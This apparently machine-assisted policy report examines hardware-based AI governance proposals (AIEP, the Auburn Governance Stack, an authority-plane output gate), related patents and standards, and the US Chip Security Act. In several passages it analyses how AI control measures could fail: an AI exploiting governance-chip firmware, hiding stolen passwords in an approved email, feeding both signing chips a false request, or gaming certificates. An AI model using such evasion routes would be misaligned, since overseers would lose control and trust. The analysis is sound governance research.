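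Fields (2026), in *AGS-1 Auburn Governance Stack Architecture Specification*, argues more narrowly that unless hardware protects the code that measures a model, compromised software could fabricate every measurement. The authority-plane proposal, *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis*, objects that output filters act too late and that a capable AI could get around human supervisors. It was online by April 2026 on Futurium, a European Commission website that publishes posts from the public.

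### AIEP: a chip that polices the AI

AIEP consists of more than 70 specifications. The main component is a "governance chip" with its own keys, clock and power management.

| Part | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Governance chip | Store the AI's rules, log its activity and sign a certificate of compliance |
| Goal trigger | Read the AI's "goal vector" and intervene if it departs from the rules |
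| Swarm consensus | Make devices check each other and isolate any that break the rules |
| Identity check | Tie each chip's identity to its manufacturing record |
| Migration | Move the rules and logs to a new chip and disable the old copy |
| Co-attestation | Require a second security chip, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, to approve every operation |

Suppose an AI agent asks to delete a customer database. The deletion goes ahead only if both chips sign, so an attacker who controlled only one chip could not approve it. But if both chips receive the same false description of the request, such as "delete temporary files", both may sign.

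The goal trigger is the most ambitious part. Grassby says it would monitor the AI's actual goals through hardware instruments, without relying on the AI's own account of them. But instruments record only signals and numbers, and nobody knows of a place in a large language model where its goals are stored in readable form, so the trigger would first need a reliable way to translate the model's internal activity into goals. AIEP's *Governing Intelligence at the Hardware Layer* (2026), a web summary of Grassby's thesis, lists the use of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, among eleven unsolved problems.

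Swarm consensus could isolate a few altered devices. AIEP argues that defeating it would require compromising a large share of the devices at once. A manufacturer could do this by building a hidden function into every chip. Each chip would still have a genuine identity, so the others would accept it.

### The Auburn Governance Stack: signed vital signs

The Auburn Governance Stack uses existing TEEs to sign measurements of a model's "health". Fields divides it into seven layers, one of which contains only the underlying theory. For the layers that produce or combine evidence, Fields also states what they cannot guarantee.

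| Layer | What it produces | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | A TEE quote, firmware measurements and temperature readings | That the hardware has no undiscovered flaws |
| Model state | Five health measurements | That these cover every way a model can fail |
| Provenance | Signed records of the model's data and training | That the developer's records are true or complete |
| Composition | One signed token containing all the evidence | That the evidence is correct |

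The remaining two layers turn the token into a pass or fail and relate the result to particular laws, insurance policies or purchasing rules.

One of the health measurements is entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. If $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A model that gives four words a 25% chance each has an entropy of 2 bits. If it gives one word 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, which would fail a check with a minimum of 0.5 bits, for example. Persistently low entropy can be a sign that a model has started repeating itself. But a model can also have low entropy when it correctly completes "two plus two equals", and it can have normal entropy while explaining how to make a weapon.

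Fields (2026), in *The Model State Attestation Framework*, gives more detail on the measurements and the response to a failure:

- **Entropy.** A value below the minimum triggers an audit fault and retraining on more varied data.
- **Training stability.** The system records a fault if the gradient, which determines how much a training step changes the model, exceeds about ten times its recent average.
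- **Drift.** If users' inputs become too different from those used to validate the model, its answers carry a reduced-confidence flag until someone validates it again.

The specification is stricter because a system can only pass or fail. It is also inconsistent about what to test, so the result could depend on which part of the specification a developer follows. One passage lists chip temperature among the five mandatory measurements, but a table replaces it with a test of speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster.

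Fields combines the records in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. The TEE signs that final hash. An auditor can then check one record without seeing the others. For a million records, the check requires about 20 additional hashes.

Fields compares the stack to a financial audit, which makes fraud easier to detect but does not guarantee that a company will stay solvent. To explain why attestation cannot guarantee safety, Fields cites Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science showing that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behavioural property. The theorem does not rule out proving a property of a particular model, but the model's size and the lack of an agreed definition of "safe" are practical obstacles.

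### The authority plane: a gate for outputs

The Futurium proposal separates the computers that run a model, called the compute plane, from a protected system that decides whether to release its outputs, called the authority plane. A European hospital could run a model on American servers while the release decision stayed in Europe. Each request would go through four steps:

1. The hospital's user receives a temporary identity for the session.
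2. A signed token states the permitted purpose, the jurisdiction and the conditions for release.
3. The authority plane checks an "Algorithmic Logic Fingerprint", which is supposed to show whether the model behaved in an approved way.
4. If every check passes, the gate releases the answer and issues a receipt. If any check fails, it withholds the answer.

Several of these components appear under the same names in Das's work. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, adds a second check just before an action takes effect. Suppose the authority plane approves a $50 refund and an attacker changes it to $5,000. The permission contains a hash of the original request, so the payment system finds a mismatch and rejects the refund. The permission also works only once.

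The Futurium post promises regulators a veto over "every single token". In *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?* (2026), Das acknowledges that asking a distant server to approve each token would be too slow. With a round trip of 90 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer would take an extra minute and a half. The later design instead checks whole actions, such as a payment or the release of a file, close to where they take effect.

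Das also concedes that the foreign servers can read any unencrypted data they receive. This undermines the Futurium post's claim that an output that fails the checks "never becomes real". If a model on those servers writes instructions for a cyberattack, the servers' operator can read the instructions before they reach the gate. Das says the gate works only if there is no other way to produce the same effect, which is hard to ensure when someone else owns the servers.

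### Why isolation is not enough

Grassby is right that reasoning alone does not let an AI rewrite a chip it has no means of writing to. But the chip needs firmware and a connection to receive information, and a more capable AI is better at finding flaws in both. The Futurium post itself reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found software flaws that were 27 years old. The protection is therefore independent of an AI's capability only if the chip has no flaw the AI could reach and exploit.

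Even perfect isolation protects only the checking code, which still has to recognise harm from the information it receives. Suppose an AI agent asks to email a sales report to an approved customer and has hidden stolen passwords in the wording. A simple rule about recipients and file types would allow the email. Catching the passwords would require software that understands the text, probably another AI model. That model can also make mistakes, as Llama Guard 3 did in the tests by Jin and colleagues. Moving such a filter into an isolated chip would stop an attacker from switching it off but would not make it better at detecting harm.

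Grassby also cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people or machines aim for it. The thesis claims that issuing compliance certificates from hardware makes this kind of gaming "physically impossible", but the hardware only prevents forgery. An AI could still learn which behaviour earns a genuine certificate. AIEP would monitor the model's reasoning to detect this, but it lists detection over long chains of reasoning as another unsolved problem.

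AIEP acknowledges that its hardware "does not address specification adequacy", meaning whether the rules are good enough, and calls this the central open problem. It proposes an independent foundation to oversee the rules. Any way of updating them gives an attacker something to target, such as the signing key or the people who hold it, but if nobody can update them, mistakes are permanent.

Isolation is most useful for rules that a simple program can check. In one of Das's tests, the gate lets an AI add a diagnosis to a patient's record but not delete the record or export it in bulk. The AI cannot remove these restrictions if the hardware is sound. But the gate does not check whether the diagnosis is correct, so it would also let through a dangerous mistake.

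### Prototypes, patents and licences

| | AIEP | Auburn | Authority plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Software emulator; no chip yet | Fields knew of no complete system in February 2026 | Python reference code |
| Measurements | The web summary gives none | Proposed limits, but no complete system to test | Software tests and timings by Das |
| Patent position | UK application number; no grant shown | "Auburn Patent Family"; no number in the ownership declaration | International applications; no grant shown |
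| Licence | Apache 2.0 for the specifications, plus commercial licences | Free for non-commercial use, with no adaptations | Fair terms, possibly with a fee, for claims that an adopted IETF standard needs |

AIEP's emulator demonstrates the messages and records that the governance chip would handle. It does not simulate the chip, so it provides no evidence about isolation. Grassby's thesis labels many statements "Demonstrated" but mostly cites AIEP's own specifications for them. Grassby wrote the thesis with help from Anthropic's Claude and calls this a "proof of concept" for governing AI, but Claude's help with writing is not evidence that a chip could control the model.

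Outsiders could not build the complete Auburn system from the published documents. In March 2026, all five provenance documents and three of the five platform documents were still in development. Fields keeps the method for combining the evidence, the monitoring intervals, and the minimum detection rates in a private version.

Das has published the most evidence. An earlier Futurium post, *Authority Can Stay European Even if Computation Crosses Borders*, called the design "theoretically and architecturally possible". By September 2026, Das had written code that passed all 741 of its tests. Approving and carrying out a simulated payment took an average of 2.2 milliseconds and a maximum of 19 milliseconds, excluding network delays and the collection of hardware attestations. The code compares a hash that stands in for the hardware evidence, but it cannot read a real TPM or GPU report.

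Fields marks the framework "Academic Review Version", the name for the edition that omits private details. Das (2025) says in *Technical Implementation*, a submission to the EU's data-protection board, that a UK government department acknowledged the work and kept it for reference. Neither the label nor the acknowledgement shows that an independent expert has tested a design or that anyone has adopted it.

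AIEP calls GB2519826.8 its "core hardware patent", but the number has the format of a UK application rather than a granted patent. Grassby filed it in November 2025, so the patent office would normally publish it around May 2027. Fields forbids commercial use of the Auburn framework. Copyright can stop a company from selling or adapting the text, but only a patent could stop it from building a system that works the same way.

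*The Technical Blueprint for EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes the authority plane's architecture as "patent-pending" and cites an international application. The World Intellectual Property Organization publishes such applications, but only national or regional offices can grant patents. On 30 August 2026, Das said in *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-child-safe-rendering-finality* that no claims had yet been granted in the related applications it disclosed. One of them runs to about 8,598 pages. Das prepared the international filings without a patent attorney, paid for them from personal savings and cannot afford to seek patents in every country.

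Das may therefore never get patents in many places, but the published applications can still serve as prior art against later patent applications, as defensive publications do. Das's licensing promise covers only claims that someone would need to follow an adopted IETF standard, so it has no effect unless the IETF adopts one. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and the two cited here expire in March 2027 unless Das renews them.

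## Would patents help or hinder a public verification system?

Patents could help pay for verification technology, but they could also let one company block a system that the law requires, or overcharge for it. So far, no patent is known to have delayed or enabled AI verification. The danger would be greatest if a law named one patented method. A government can avoid most of that danger by acting before it chooses a method.

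### The case for patents

A start-up that spent tens of millions of dollars on a tamper-detecting enclosure would have to show it to chip makers to sell it, and without a patent any of them could copy it. With a patent, the start-up could license the design without owning a factory. But few customers would pay extra to have their chips monitored, so the patent may earn nothing until governments require verification. Public funding is an alternative to patents. ARIA paid for the main flexHEG reports, which anyone can read.

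Patents also disclose designs that inventors might otherwise keep secret. But they are not a reliable guide to finished products, as Nvidia's conflicting accounts of the H100's security processors show.

Finally, a patent owner can attach conditions to a licence. In 2016, the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licensed its CRISPR gene-editing patents to Monsanto for use on crops but prohibited some uses it considered harmful, including gene drives, which spread a trait through a wild population. The owner of a verification patent could similarly grant licences only to chip makers that publish their firmware or accept outside inspections.

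Patent licence conditions control the companies that make chips much better than those that use them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that a patent owner's patent rights over an item end when the owner sells it, whatever restrictions come with the sale. The same generally applies when a licensee makes an authorised sale. If a licence requires a chip maker to put a tamper sensor in every GPU, the patent owner can sue if the chip maker leaves the sensor out. But if a cloud company buys the GPU and disables the sensor, the owner has no patent claim against it and would need a separate contract. The conditions also end when the patent expires, and the owner can drop them earlier or sell the patent to someone who will.

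### When the law requires a patented method

Suppose two methods of locating a chip would satisfy a regulator. Method A is patented. Method B requires no licence fee but costs $10 more per chip to implement, so chip makers will pay at most $10 per chip for a licence to use A.

Then a new law requires method A. A company that earns $10,000 on each chip now loses all of it without a licence, so the patent owner can demand far more than $10. Economists call this hold-up. The invention is no better than before, but the law has removed the alternative.

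A law can reduce the risk by specifying what a check must achieve and leaving the method open. CSET's proposal does this by accepting any location method that meets its four criteria. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, takes a similar approach to data formats. It defines one way to record where a machine is, from the country down to its position in a rack, whether the evidence comes from satellites, mobile towers, signal timing or a human auditor.

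Richardson proposes a physical check in which the auditor plugs a tablet into the machine and sends a nonce. The machine signs its reply with its attestation key, so the auditor knows which machine the record is about. If somebody patented one of the other methods, companies could switch to this one, and regulators would still receive results in the same format.

#### Different rights in different countries

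Nvidia's location patent probably applies only in the United States, so a Chinese company could use the method for free in chips it made and sold in China. An American competitor would need Nvidia's permission for the same feature.

Patent owners also have to enforce their rights court by court. ParTec, a German supercomputer company, has sued Nvidia in the Munich division of Europe's Unified Patent Court and Microsoft in Texas, according to ip fray, a patent-litigation news site. Courts can reach different conclusions about similar technology, which makes it harder to plan a verification system for many countries.

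#### Equipment that rivals can build

A treaty between rivals needs equipment that each side can inspect and preferably manufacture. A patent can stop a government's suppliers from building copies where the patent is in force, though it does not stop anyone from reading the design. In the United States, even a test copy may infringe because the research exemption is very narrow. Many European countries allow more experiments on a patented invention.

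China would be reluctant to join an agreement that required its companies to pay an American one for every inspected chip, and the United States would object to the reverse. Trade secrets may be a bigger obstacle. The flexHEG design is meant to be published in full, but a company can disclose enough to get a patent and still keep its chip layouts and firmware secret.

### How standards bodies handle patents

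Standards bodies face the hold-up problem whenever they choose a technology, because companies then build products around it. Two such bodies are behind much of today's attestation technology. To deal with the problem, the Trusted Computing Group relies mainly on its members' promises to license their patents, while the IETF relies mainly on patent disclosure.

| | Trusted Computing Group | IETF |
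|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Member companies | Anyone, as an individual |
| Must owners license? | Members generally agree to license the patents that a specification needs to other members | No, but the IETF asks owners to state their terms |
| Must owners disclose? | The licensing promise does most of the work | Participants must disclose relevant patents that they know of and that they or their employers own |
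| Can owners charge? | Yes, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms | Yes, but working groups generally prefer technology that is free to use |
| Does the policy bind outsiders? | No | No |

"Reasonable and non-discriminatory" means similar companies should get similar terms, at a price that doesn't exploit the standard's success. The phrase doesn't set the price, and patent holders and licensees can disagree widely about what is reasonable. When Microsoft and Motorola fought over patents on Wi-Fi and video compression, Motorola's opening demand would have cost Microsoft about $4 billion a year by Microsoft's estimate. In 2013 the judge set a royalty of about $1.8 million a year.

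The IETF requires participants to disclose only the patents they personally know about. They do not have to search their employers' patents, and a company whose staff stay out of the discussion has no duty to disclose. The IETF is stricter about security features that a standard makes compulsory. Its policy is to avoid technology with known patent claims in these features, unless the owner offers a free licence or there is a very good reason to use the technology anyway. If the authority plane were compulsory, Das's offer to license it on fair terms, possibly for a fee, would not meet the free-licence condition.

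### A geofencing draft and Nvidia's patent

*V-PEA* (Krishnan, 2026), a draft for the IETF, shows how close a proposed standard can come to an existing patent. It describes how a server can prove that it is running approved software inside an approved area, a restriction known as geofencing. A company might require this proof before sending the server a decryption key or a model's weights. *V-PEA* develops an earlier draft called V-GAP, *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

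Nvidia's patent, *Remote attestation of device location*, also combines a machine's state and location in evidence that a TPM signs. The table compares the elements of its claim 1 with the text of the June 2026 draft.

| Element of Nvidia's claim 1 | Corresponding text in V-PEA |
|---|---|
| A positioning circuit | A location sensor, such as a satellite receiver or mobile modem |
| A cryptoprocessor | A TPM |
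| Measurements of the device's state, including its kernel | TPM registers that record the state of the firmware and operating system, plus a hash of the program that manages the server's software identities |
| Geographic coordinates from the positioning circuit | Latitude, longitude and accuracy, or a zero-knowledge proof that the server is in the area |
| A hash chain representing both the measurements and the coordinates | The registers chain the measurements; a hash of the location goes into a separate field of the quote |
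| Storage of that hash chain in the cryptoprocessor | The TPM stores the registers; the draft does not require it to store the location in one |
| Values that a verifier can use to check both state and location | One signed quote covering both |

The entries within each of the first four rows are similar, apart from the option of using a zero-knowledge proof. The clearest difference is where the location enters the evidence.

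In the earlier toy example, Nvidia's method changes the register from 79 to 44 when a machine in Singapore adds its latitude, 01. In V-PEA the register stays at 79. The server hashes the location together with the verifier's nonce and other data, and the TPM signs that hash alongside the register. With a nonce of 55 and no other data, the hash is 69, the remainder when 5501 is divided by 97.

| | Singapore (01) | Shenzhen (23) |
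|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's patent: value in the register | 44 | 66 |
| V-PEA: value in the register | 79 | 79 |
| V-PEA: hash of nonce and location | 69 | 91 |

With V-PEA, the verifier can see immediately that the software is unchanged and the location is different. The server can also take a new location reading for each check, whereas Nvidia's method records the location at start-up.

Other parts of the draft complicate the comparison. An optional audit log links each bundle of evidence to the previous one by hashing them together:

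$$c_n = H(c_{n-1} \,\|\, H(b_n)),$$

where $b_n$ is the bundle from check number $n$ and $c_n$ is the new value of the log. This is also a hash chain, and each bundle contains the signed quote and the location hash. But the draft does not require the TPM to store the log. The draft's demonstration software also uses a TPM register, number 15, to guard against changes between a check and the use of its result. Krishnan does not specify what the software puts there. If a product put the location in that register, it would look more like Nvidia's method.

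None of this establishes whether V-PEA infringes the patent. That would depend on how a court interpreted the claim and how a particular product worked.

Fake satellite signals could deceive either method. For the highest level of trust, Krishnan suggests satellite signals with built-in authentication, a matching location from a mobile network, and software that looks for suspicious readings. Those safeguards improve the evidence but don't rule out patent infringement, because a product that contains every element of a claim can infringe even if it has additional features.

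#### Where a patent warning would appear

V-PEA does not mention any patents. IETF rules keep specific patents out of drafts, and owners file their disclosures in a separate public database. Anyone planning to build the system should check there, but finding no entry for Nvidia's patent would be little evidence that the patent does not cover the system. Nvidia's staff would have to disclose it only if they took part in work on the draft and knew that the patent might cover it. The March version lists five authors, who worked for JPMorgan Chase, Intel, Telefonica, Oracle and Aryaka. Others who know of the patent may report it but do not have to.

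The demonstration software has an Apache 2.0 licence, under which contributors license their own patents on the code they contribute, but they cannot license Nvidia's. The drafts also came too late to count as prior art against Nvidia's patent, because Nvidia applied for it in October 2021.

### Can a patent owner stop chip sales?

In September 2024, Xockets, a small Texas company, sued Nvidia, Microsoft and RPX, a company that helps businesses manage patent risks, for patent infringement and for conspiring to keep down the price of Xockets' technology. The patents concern data processing units (DPUs), chips that handle traffic between servers. Xockets claims that Mellanox, a networking company, copied its invention before Nvidia bought Mellanox in 2020 (Hetzner, 2024, *Nvidia faces billion-dollar patent challenge over its new AI Blackwell chips*).

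Xockets asked the court to block the launch of servers with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, but the servers still reached customers. Robert Cote, a Xockets board member, said blocking the launch would allow time to negotiate a licence or sell the company. He also estimated that the technology had saved Nvidia's customers $40,000 to $45,000 on each of a million servers, or at least $40 billion in total, and said Xockets wanted a share. The defendants denied the allegations. According to Law360's *Xockets, Inc. v. NVIDIA Corporation et al*, Microsoft argued that Xockets lacked the evidence for an injunction, and Nvidia suggested that any harm to Xockets might come from the "low patent quality".

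In May 2026 Xockets asked the US International Trade Commission (USITC), a federal agency, to ban imports of the products, this time also naming Amazon. The Commission opened an investigation on 9 June, without deciding whether anyone had infringed the patents. USITC's *Notice of Institution of Investigation* (2026) lists five patents and describes the accused products as "rack-scale GPU computing systems with network switches", along with their components. MLex's *Xockets patent, antitrust suit against Microsoft, others stayed during USITC case* (2026) reports that a Texas judge paused the original lawsuit in July while the Commission considers the case. Such cases often take about a year and a half, so a final decision may not come until late 2027.

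This could affect verification hardware, even though none of it is about verification. DPUs are often network cards, which Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting for flexHEG. A networking patent might therefore cover a governance device that the patent's inventor did not foresee.

#### Why the choice of forum matters

In US courts, winning a patent case does not automatically stop the other side's sales. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), an owner who wants an injunction has had to show four things:

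- it has suffered harm that cannot be undone
- money would not be enough to compensate it
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an injunction
- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

Companies that own patents but make no products usually struggle with the first two, because they were going to accept money anyway. Collision Communications, for example, won $445 million from Samsung, but in May 2026 the judge refused to ban the infringing products. Crouch (2026) explains in *Categorical Rules Cut Both Ways* that the judge rejected Collision's argument that courts should presume continuing infringement causes irreparable harm, but left room for some such companies to get injunctions. The US Justice Department and patent office had made a similar case for flexibility, though ip fray (2026) saw no sign that their submission influenced the result.

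A patent holder that sells competing products can get an injunction more easily, since it can argue that it is losing customers. Nvidia and other chip makers may therefore be better able than independent inventors to block a rival's verification feature. If the law required the feature, the rival could argue that an injunction would harm the public.

The Trade Commission does not apply the *eBay* test. If it finds infringement, it normally bans the imports, though it must consider the effects on public health and welfare, competition, American production and consumers. Import bans could be powerful against AI chips because TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan. The law firm Sterne Kessler describes a case against Google and Samsung in which the Justice Department and patent office urged the Commission in November 2025 to keep exceptions to such bans narrow.

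After a ban is issued, the US Trade Representative has 60 days to cancel it for policy reasons, according to USITC (2026). In 2013, the Obama administration cancelled a ban that Samsung had won on some older iPhones and iPads, based on a patent Samsung had promised to license on fair terms. A later administration could do the same for chips that a verification law depended on.

### Using an invention without the owner's permission

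The US government can use any invention covered by a US patent without the owner's permission. Under section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code, the owner can sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get an injunction. The rule also protects companies that use the invention for the government with its authorisation or consent.

*IRIS v. Japan Airlines* (2014) suggests that a chip maker obeying a verification law could be acting "for the government". IRIS owned a patent related to electronic passports and sued the airline for checking them at American airports. The appeals court dismissed the case because federal law required the airline to examine passports, which it could not do without using the patented method. The checks also helped the government protect the border. IRIS could seek payment only from the government.

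By the same reasoning, taxpayers might have to pay if Congress required a patented attestation method that had no substitute. If the law allowed several methods, a chip maker that chose the patented one would have a weaker defence against an infringement claim, because it could have complied without infringing. Flexible rules therefore reduce the risk of hold-up but may leave companies to deal with patent owners themselves. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since a company with a free alternative can use it.

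Britain has a similar rule, called Crown use, but its courts have interpreted it narrowly. Vodafone relied on it to defend a system it had set up, at the government's request, to give emergency services priority on its mobile network. The Court of Appeal rejected the defence in 2021 because the government had neither expressly authorised Vodafone to use the patent nor asked for something that could only be done by infringing it. A British verification law could avoid such a dispute by giving the authorisation in writing.

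Other countries can issue compulsory licences, which let a company use a patent without the owner's consent in return for payment. World Trade Organization rules normally require the company to try to negotiate first, though governments can waive this in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. For semiconductor technology, governments may issue compulsory licences only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anti-competitive behaviour.

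That restriction could matter a great deal for AI chips. A government that built its own inspection equipment would have a good argument that the use was public and non-commercial. The argument would be weaker for Nvidia or Huawei, which would put the invention in chips they sell for profit. A compulsory licence also gives a company only the legal right to use an invention. The owner does not have to provide firmware, manufacturing files or engineers to explain how to make it work.

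### Promising not to sue

Patent owners can also voluntarily give up some of their rights. In 2020, Intel, Microsoft, Amazon and others joined the Open COVID Pledge, which let anyone use certain patents for free to fight the pandemic. Chip companies could make a similar pledge for verification, which might cost them little if they make their money selling chips.

The value of a patent pledge depends on its terms. In 2014, Tesla promised not to sue anyone who used its patents "in good faith". It later explained that this excluded companies that had enforced their own patents against Tesla or challenged Tesla's patents. A company relying on such a pledge may therefore have to give up some of its own legal options. Other pledges expire, or leave it unclear whether they bind later buyers of the patents.

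A government choosing a verification method could ask the patent owner for a written licence that is free or has a fixed maximum price, lasts as long as the patents, and binds any future owner. It should ask before naming the method in law, while the owner still has competitors. The licence would not cover other companies' patents, so the government would also need to search for those and keep a second method available.

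## What would the law require, and what stands in the way?

As of 9 December 2026, no American statute required location verification for AI chips. That may soon change, because congressional negotiators have put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The Act would require some kind of check on advanced AI chips sold abroad, and would accept ping-based location verification as one option. It would not require anyone to prove which model a chip runs or how the model behaves.

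### Where the bill stands

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text in March 2026. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He agreed on 3 December, the day his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

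On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It takes language from the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

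None of this is law yet. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the House Rules Committee was due to take up the text on 9 December. Both chambers would then hold final votes, and the president would have to sign it. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days. Some feared that linking the defence bill to a temporary budget would raise the risk of a government shutdown.

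The details below come from an amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The December wording may differ, since negotiators had more than five months to change it, and companies will have to follow that version if Congress passes it.

### Which chips and which checks

The amendment covers AI chips, and computers containing them, that already fall under certain export-control categories and are designed or marketed for data centres. Gaming cards would be exempt even if a buyer put a thousand of them in a data centre. The amendment also leaves out CPUs and most network switches, and does not apply to any chip inside the United States.

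Within a year of enactment, every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". That term covers countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others the Commerce Department names. There would be four ways to comply.

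| Mechanism | What happens | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Someone audits or counts the chips at the approved site from time to time | The owner not moving chips between visits |
| Company attestation | A company periodically confirms that it can account for all its chips | The company's records and honesty |
| Ping-based verification | A landmark server times the chip's replies, using secure software or firmware | The chip's signing key and firmware |
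| Another method | Anything that Commerce finds can show, "with significant confidence", that nobody has diverted the chip | Commerce's judgement |

"Attestation" in the second row means a statement by a company, not a signature from a chip. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, be owned by a company that does, or satisfy the Commerce Department that it is reliable. An American company must also certify that it keeps secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal.

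Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a yearly statement from an American cloud company with a data centre in Ireland but demand hourly pings from an unfamiliar buyer in Malaysia.

The amendment also lists measures it does not direct Commerce to require, including a kill switch, geofencing that limits what a chip can do, and a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The list stops Commerce from claiming that this law obliges it to order a kill switch, but it is not a ban, because it leaves the department's other export-control powers unchanged.

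Because the law would leave out hardware changes, it would not direct Commerce to require most of the more ambitious designs, such as a 5G radio in the GPU's package or a flexHEG guarantee processor. The firmware-based pings that CSET recommends would fit within the law.

### Deadlines, reports and later studies

Each deadline in the amendment runs from the day the bill becomes law. The dates below assume the president signs it on 31 December 2026.

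| Deadline | Date | What Commerce has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Recommend mechanisms to Congress, with a plan for introducing them |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Propose regulations |
| 1 year | 31 December 2027 | Issue the final rule |
| 2 years | 31 December 2028 | Report on possible improvements, then repeat the study yearly for three years |
| Up to 2 years after each study | 31 December 2030, for the first | Require the improved mechanisms, if it considers them appropriate |

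The first rule can require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. A better technique invented in the summer of 2027 would arguably have to wait for the later studies.

Those studies could be the most useful part of the law for hardware attestation in general. Commerce would have to examine how easily an owner could tamper with each method, whether it slows the chip down, and whether it introduces new security flaws. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. Petrie and Aarne could not reliably estimate the cost of breaking a tamper-proof enclosure, so even a rough official figure would help.

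The final rule "may" require companies to tell BIS, the department's export-control bureau, when a mechanism fails to rule out that a chip has gone to a destination of concern. Reportable cases would include evidence that someone had tampered with the chip or faked its replies. Companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, since many failures will have innocent causes.

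Commerce could also keep a register of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips to supply information for it. Breaking the rules would count as violating the Export Control Reform Act, which can punish wilful violations with fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### How the bill has changed since May 2025

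The *Chip Security Act* has moved away from building checks into chips. A July 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) shows the first changes marked on the original text.

| Version | Deadline for the first requirement | What the mechanism has to verify | Notable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 180 days | The chip's location | Chips must be "outfitted with" a mechanism |
| July 2025 draft | 1 year | The chip's location | Chips must be "secured by" a mechanism, which can be an inspection |
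| March 2026 committee version | 1 year | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | "To the maximum extent practicable" |
| June 2026 amendment | 1 year | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip | Only as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |

The change from "outfitted with" to "secured by" means that the chip no longer has to contain a mechanism, since a human guard could secure it. By June 2026 Commerce also had much more discretion. If its report to Congress recommended only inspections and company statements, a rule that required no pings would satisfy the amendment.

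The June amendment also weakened the duty to report diversion. The July 2025 draft required licence holders to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. The amendment let Commerce decide whether to require reports, and limited them to diversion to a destination of concern. Suppose a Malaysian company resells its servers to another Malaysian company that works for a client in Beijing. A licensed exporter that learned of the change of user would have had to report it under the 2025 draft, but might not have to under the June amendment, because the servers never left Malaysia.

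The older duty was also weak because a company with no information has nothing to report. Senators asked Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would keep investigating. Neither a ping nor the June trigger, a failed check, depends on what the seller believes.

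The May 2025 bill also required Commerce to study "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. These subjects are the closest to the wider proposals for governing AI, because workload verification could show what a chip was computing, and changing how it functions could mean switching it off. The June amendment does not list either subject for study. Commerce could still include them under a general heading for other methods of preventing unauthorised use, but it would not have to.

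### The case for a mandate

The bill's supporters argue that export controls fail if nobody knows where the chips go after sale. The July 2025 draft calls illegal diversion, particularly to China, "a significant and growing issue". It also gives a commercial reason for the checks, which is that detecting smuggling more reliably could let Commerce relax its controls elsewhere and allow friendly countries larger shipments with less paperwork. The June amendment calls for Commerce to recommend such changes but does not guarantee any, so chip makers would pay for the checks before knowing whether they would gain new markets.

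Both parties want tighter enforcement. At the December hearing, Scott said that Chinese developers were reaching advanced American chips remotely through Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not detect this remote access. Scott also asked whether "supposedly American companies" could be trusted with the technology "without perpetual oversight". The bill, however, lets American companies comply by vouching for themselves.

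Companies that sell location verification for AI chips, such as the start-up Lucid Computing, would gain customers from a mandate. They know the technology well, but they have an interest in calling it ready.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026 and also described them as "new" and "untested".

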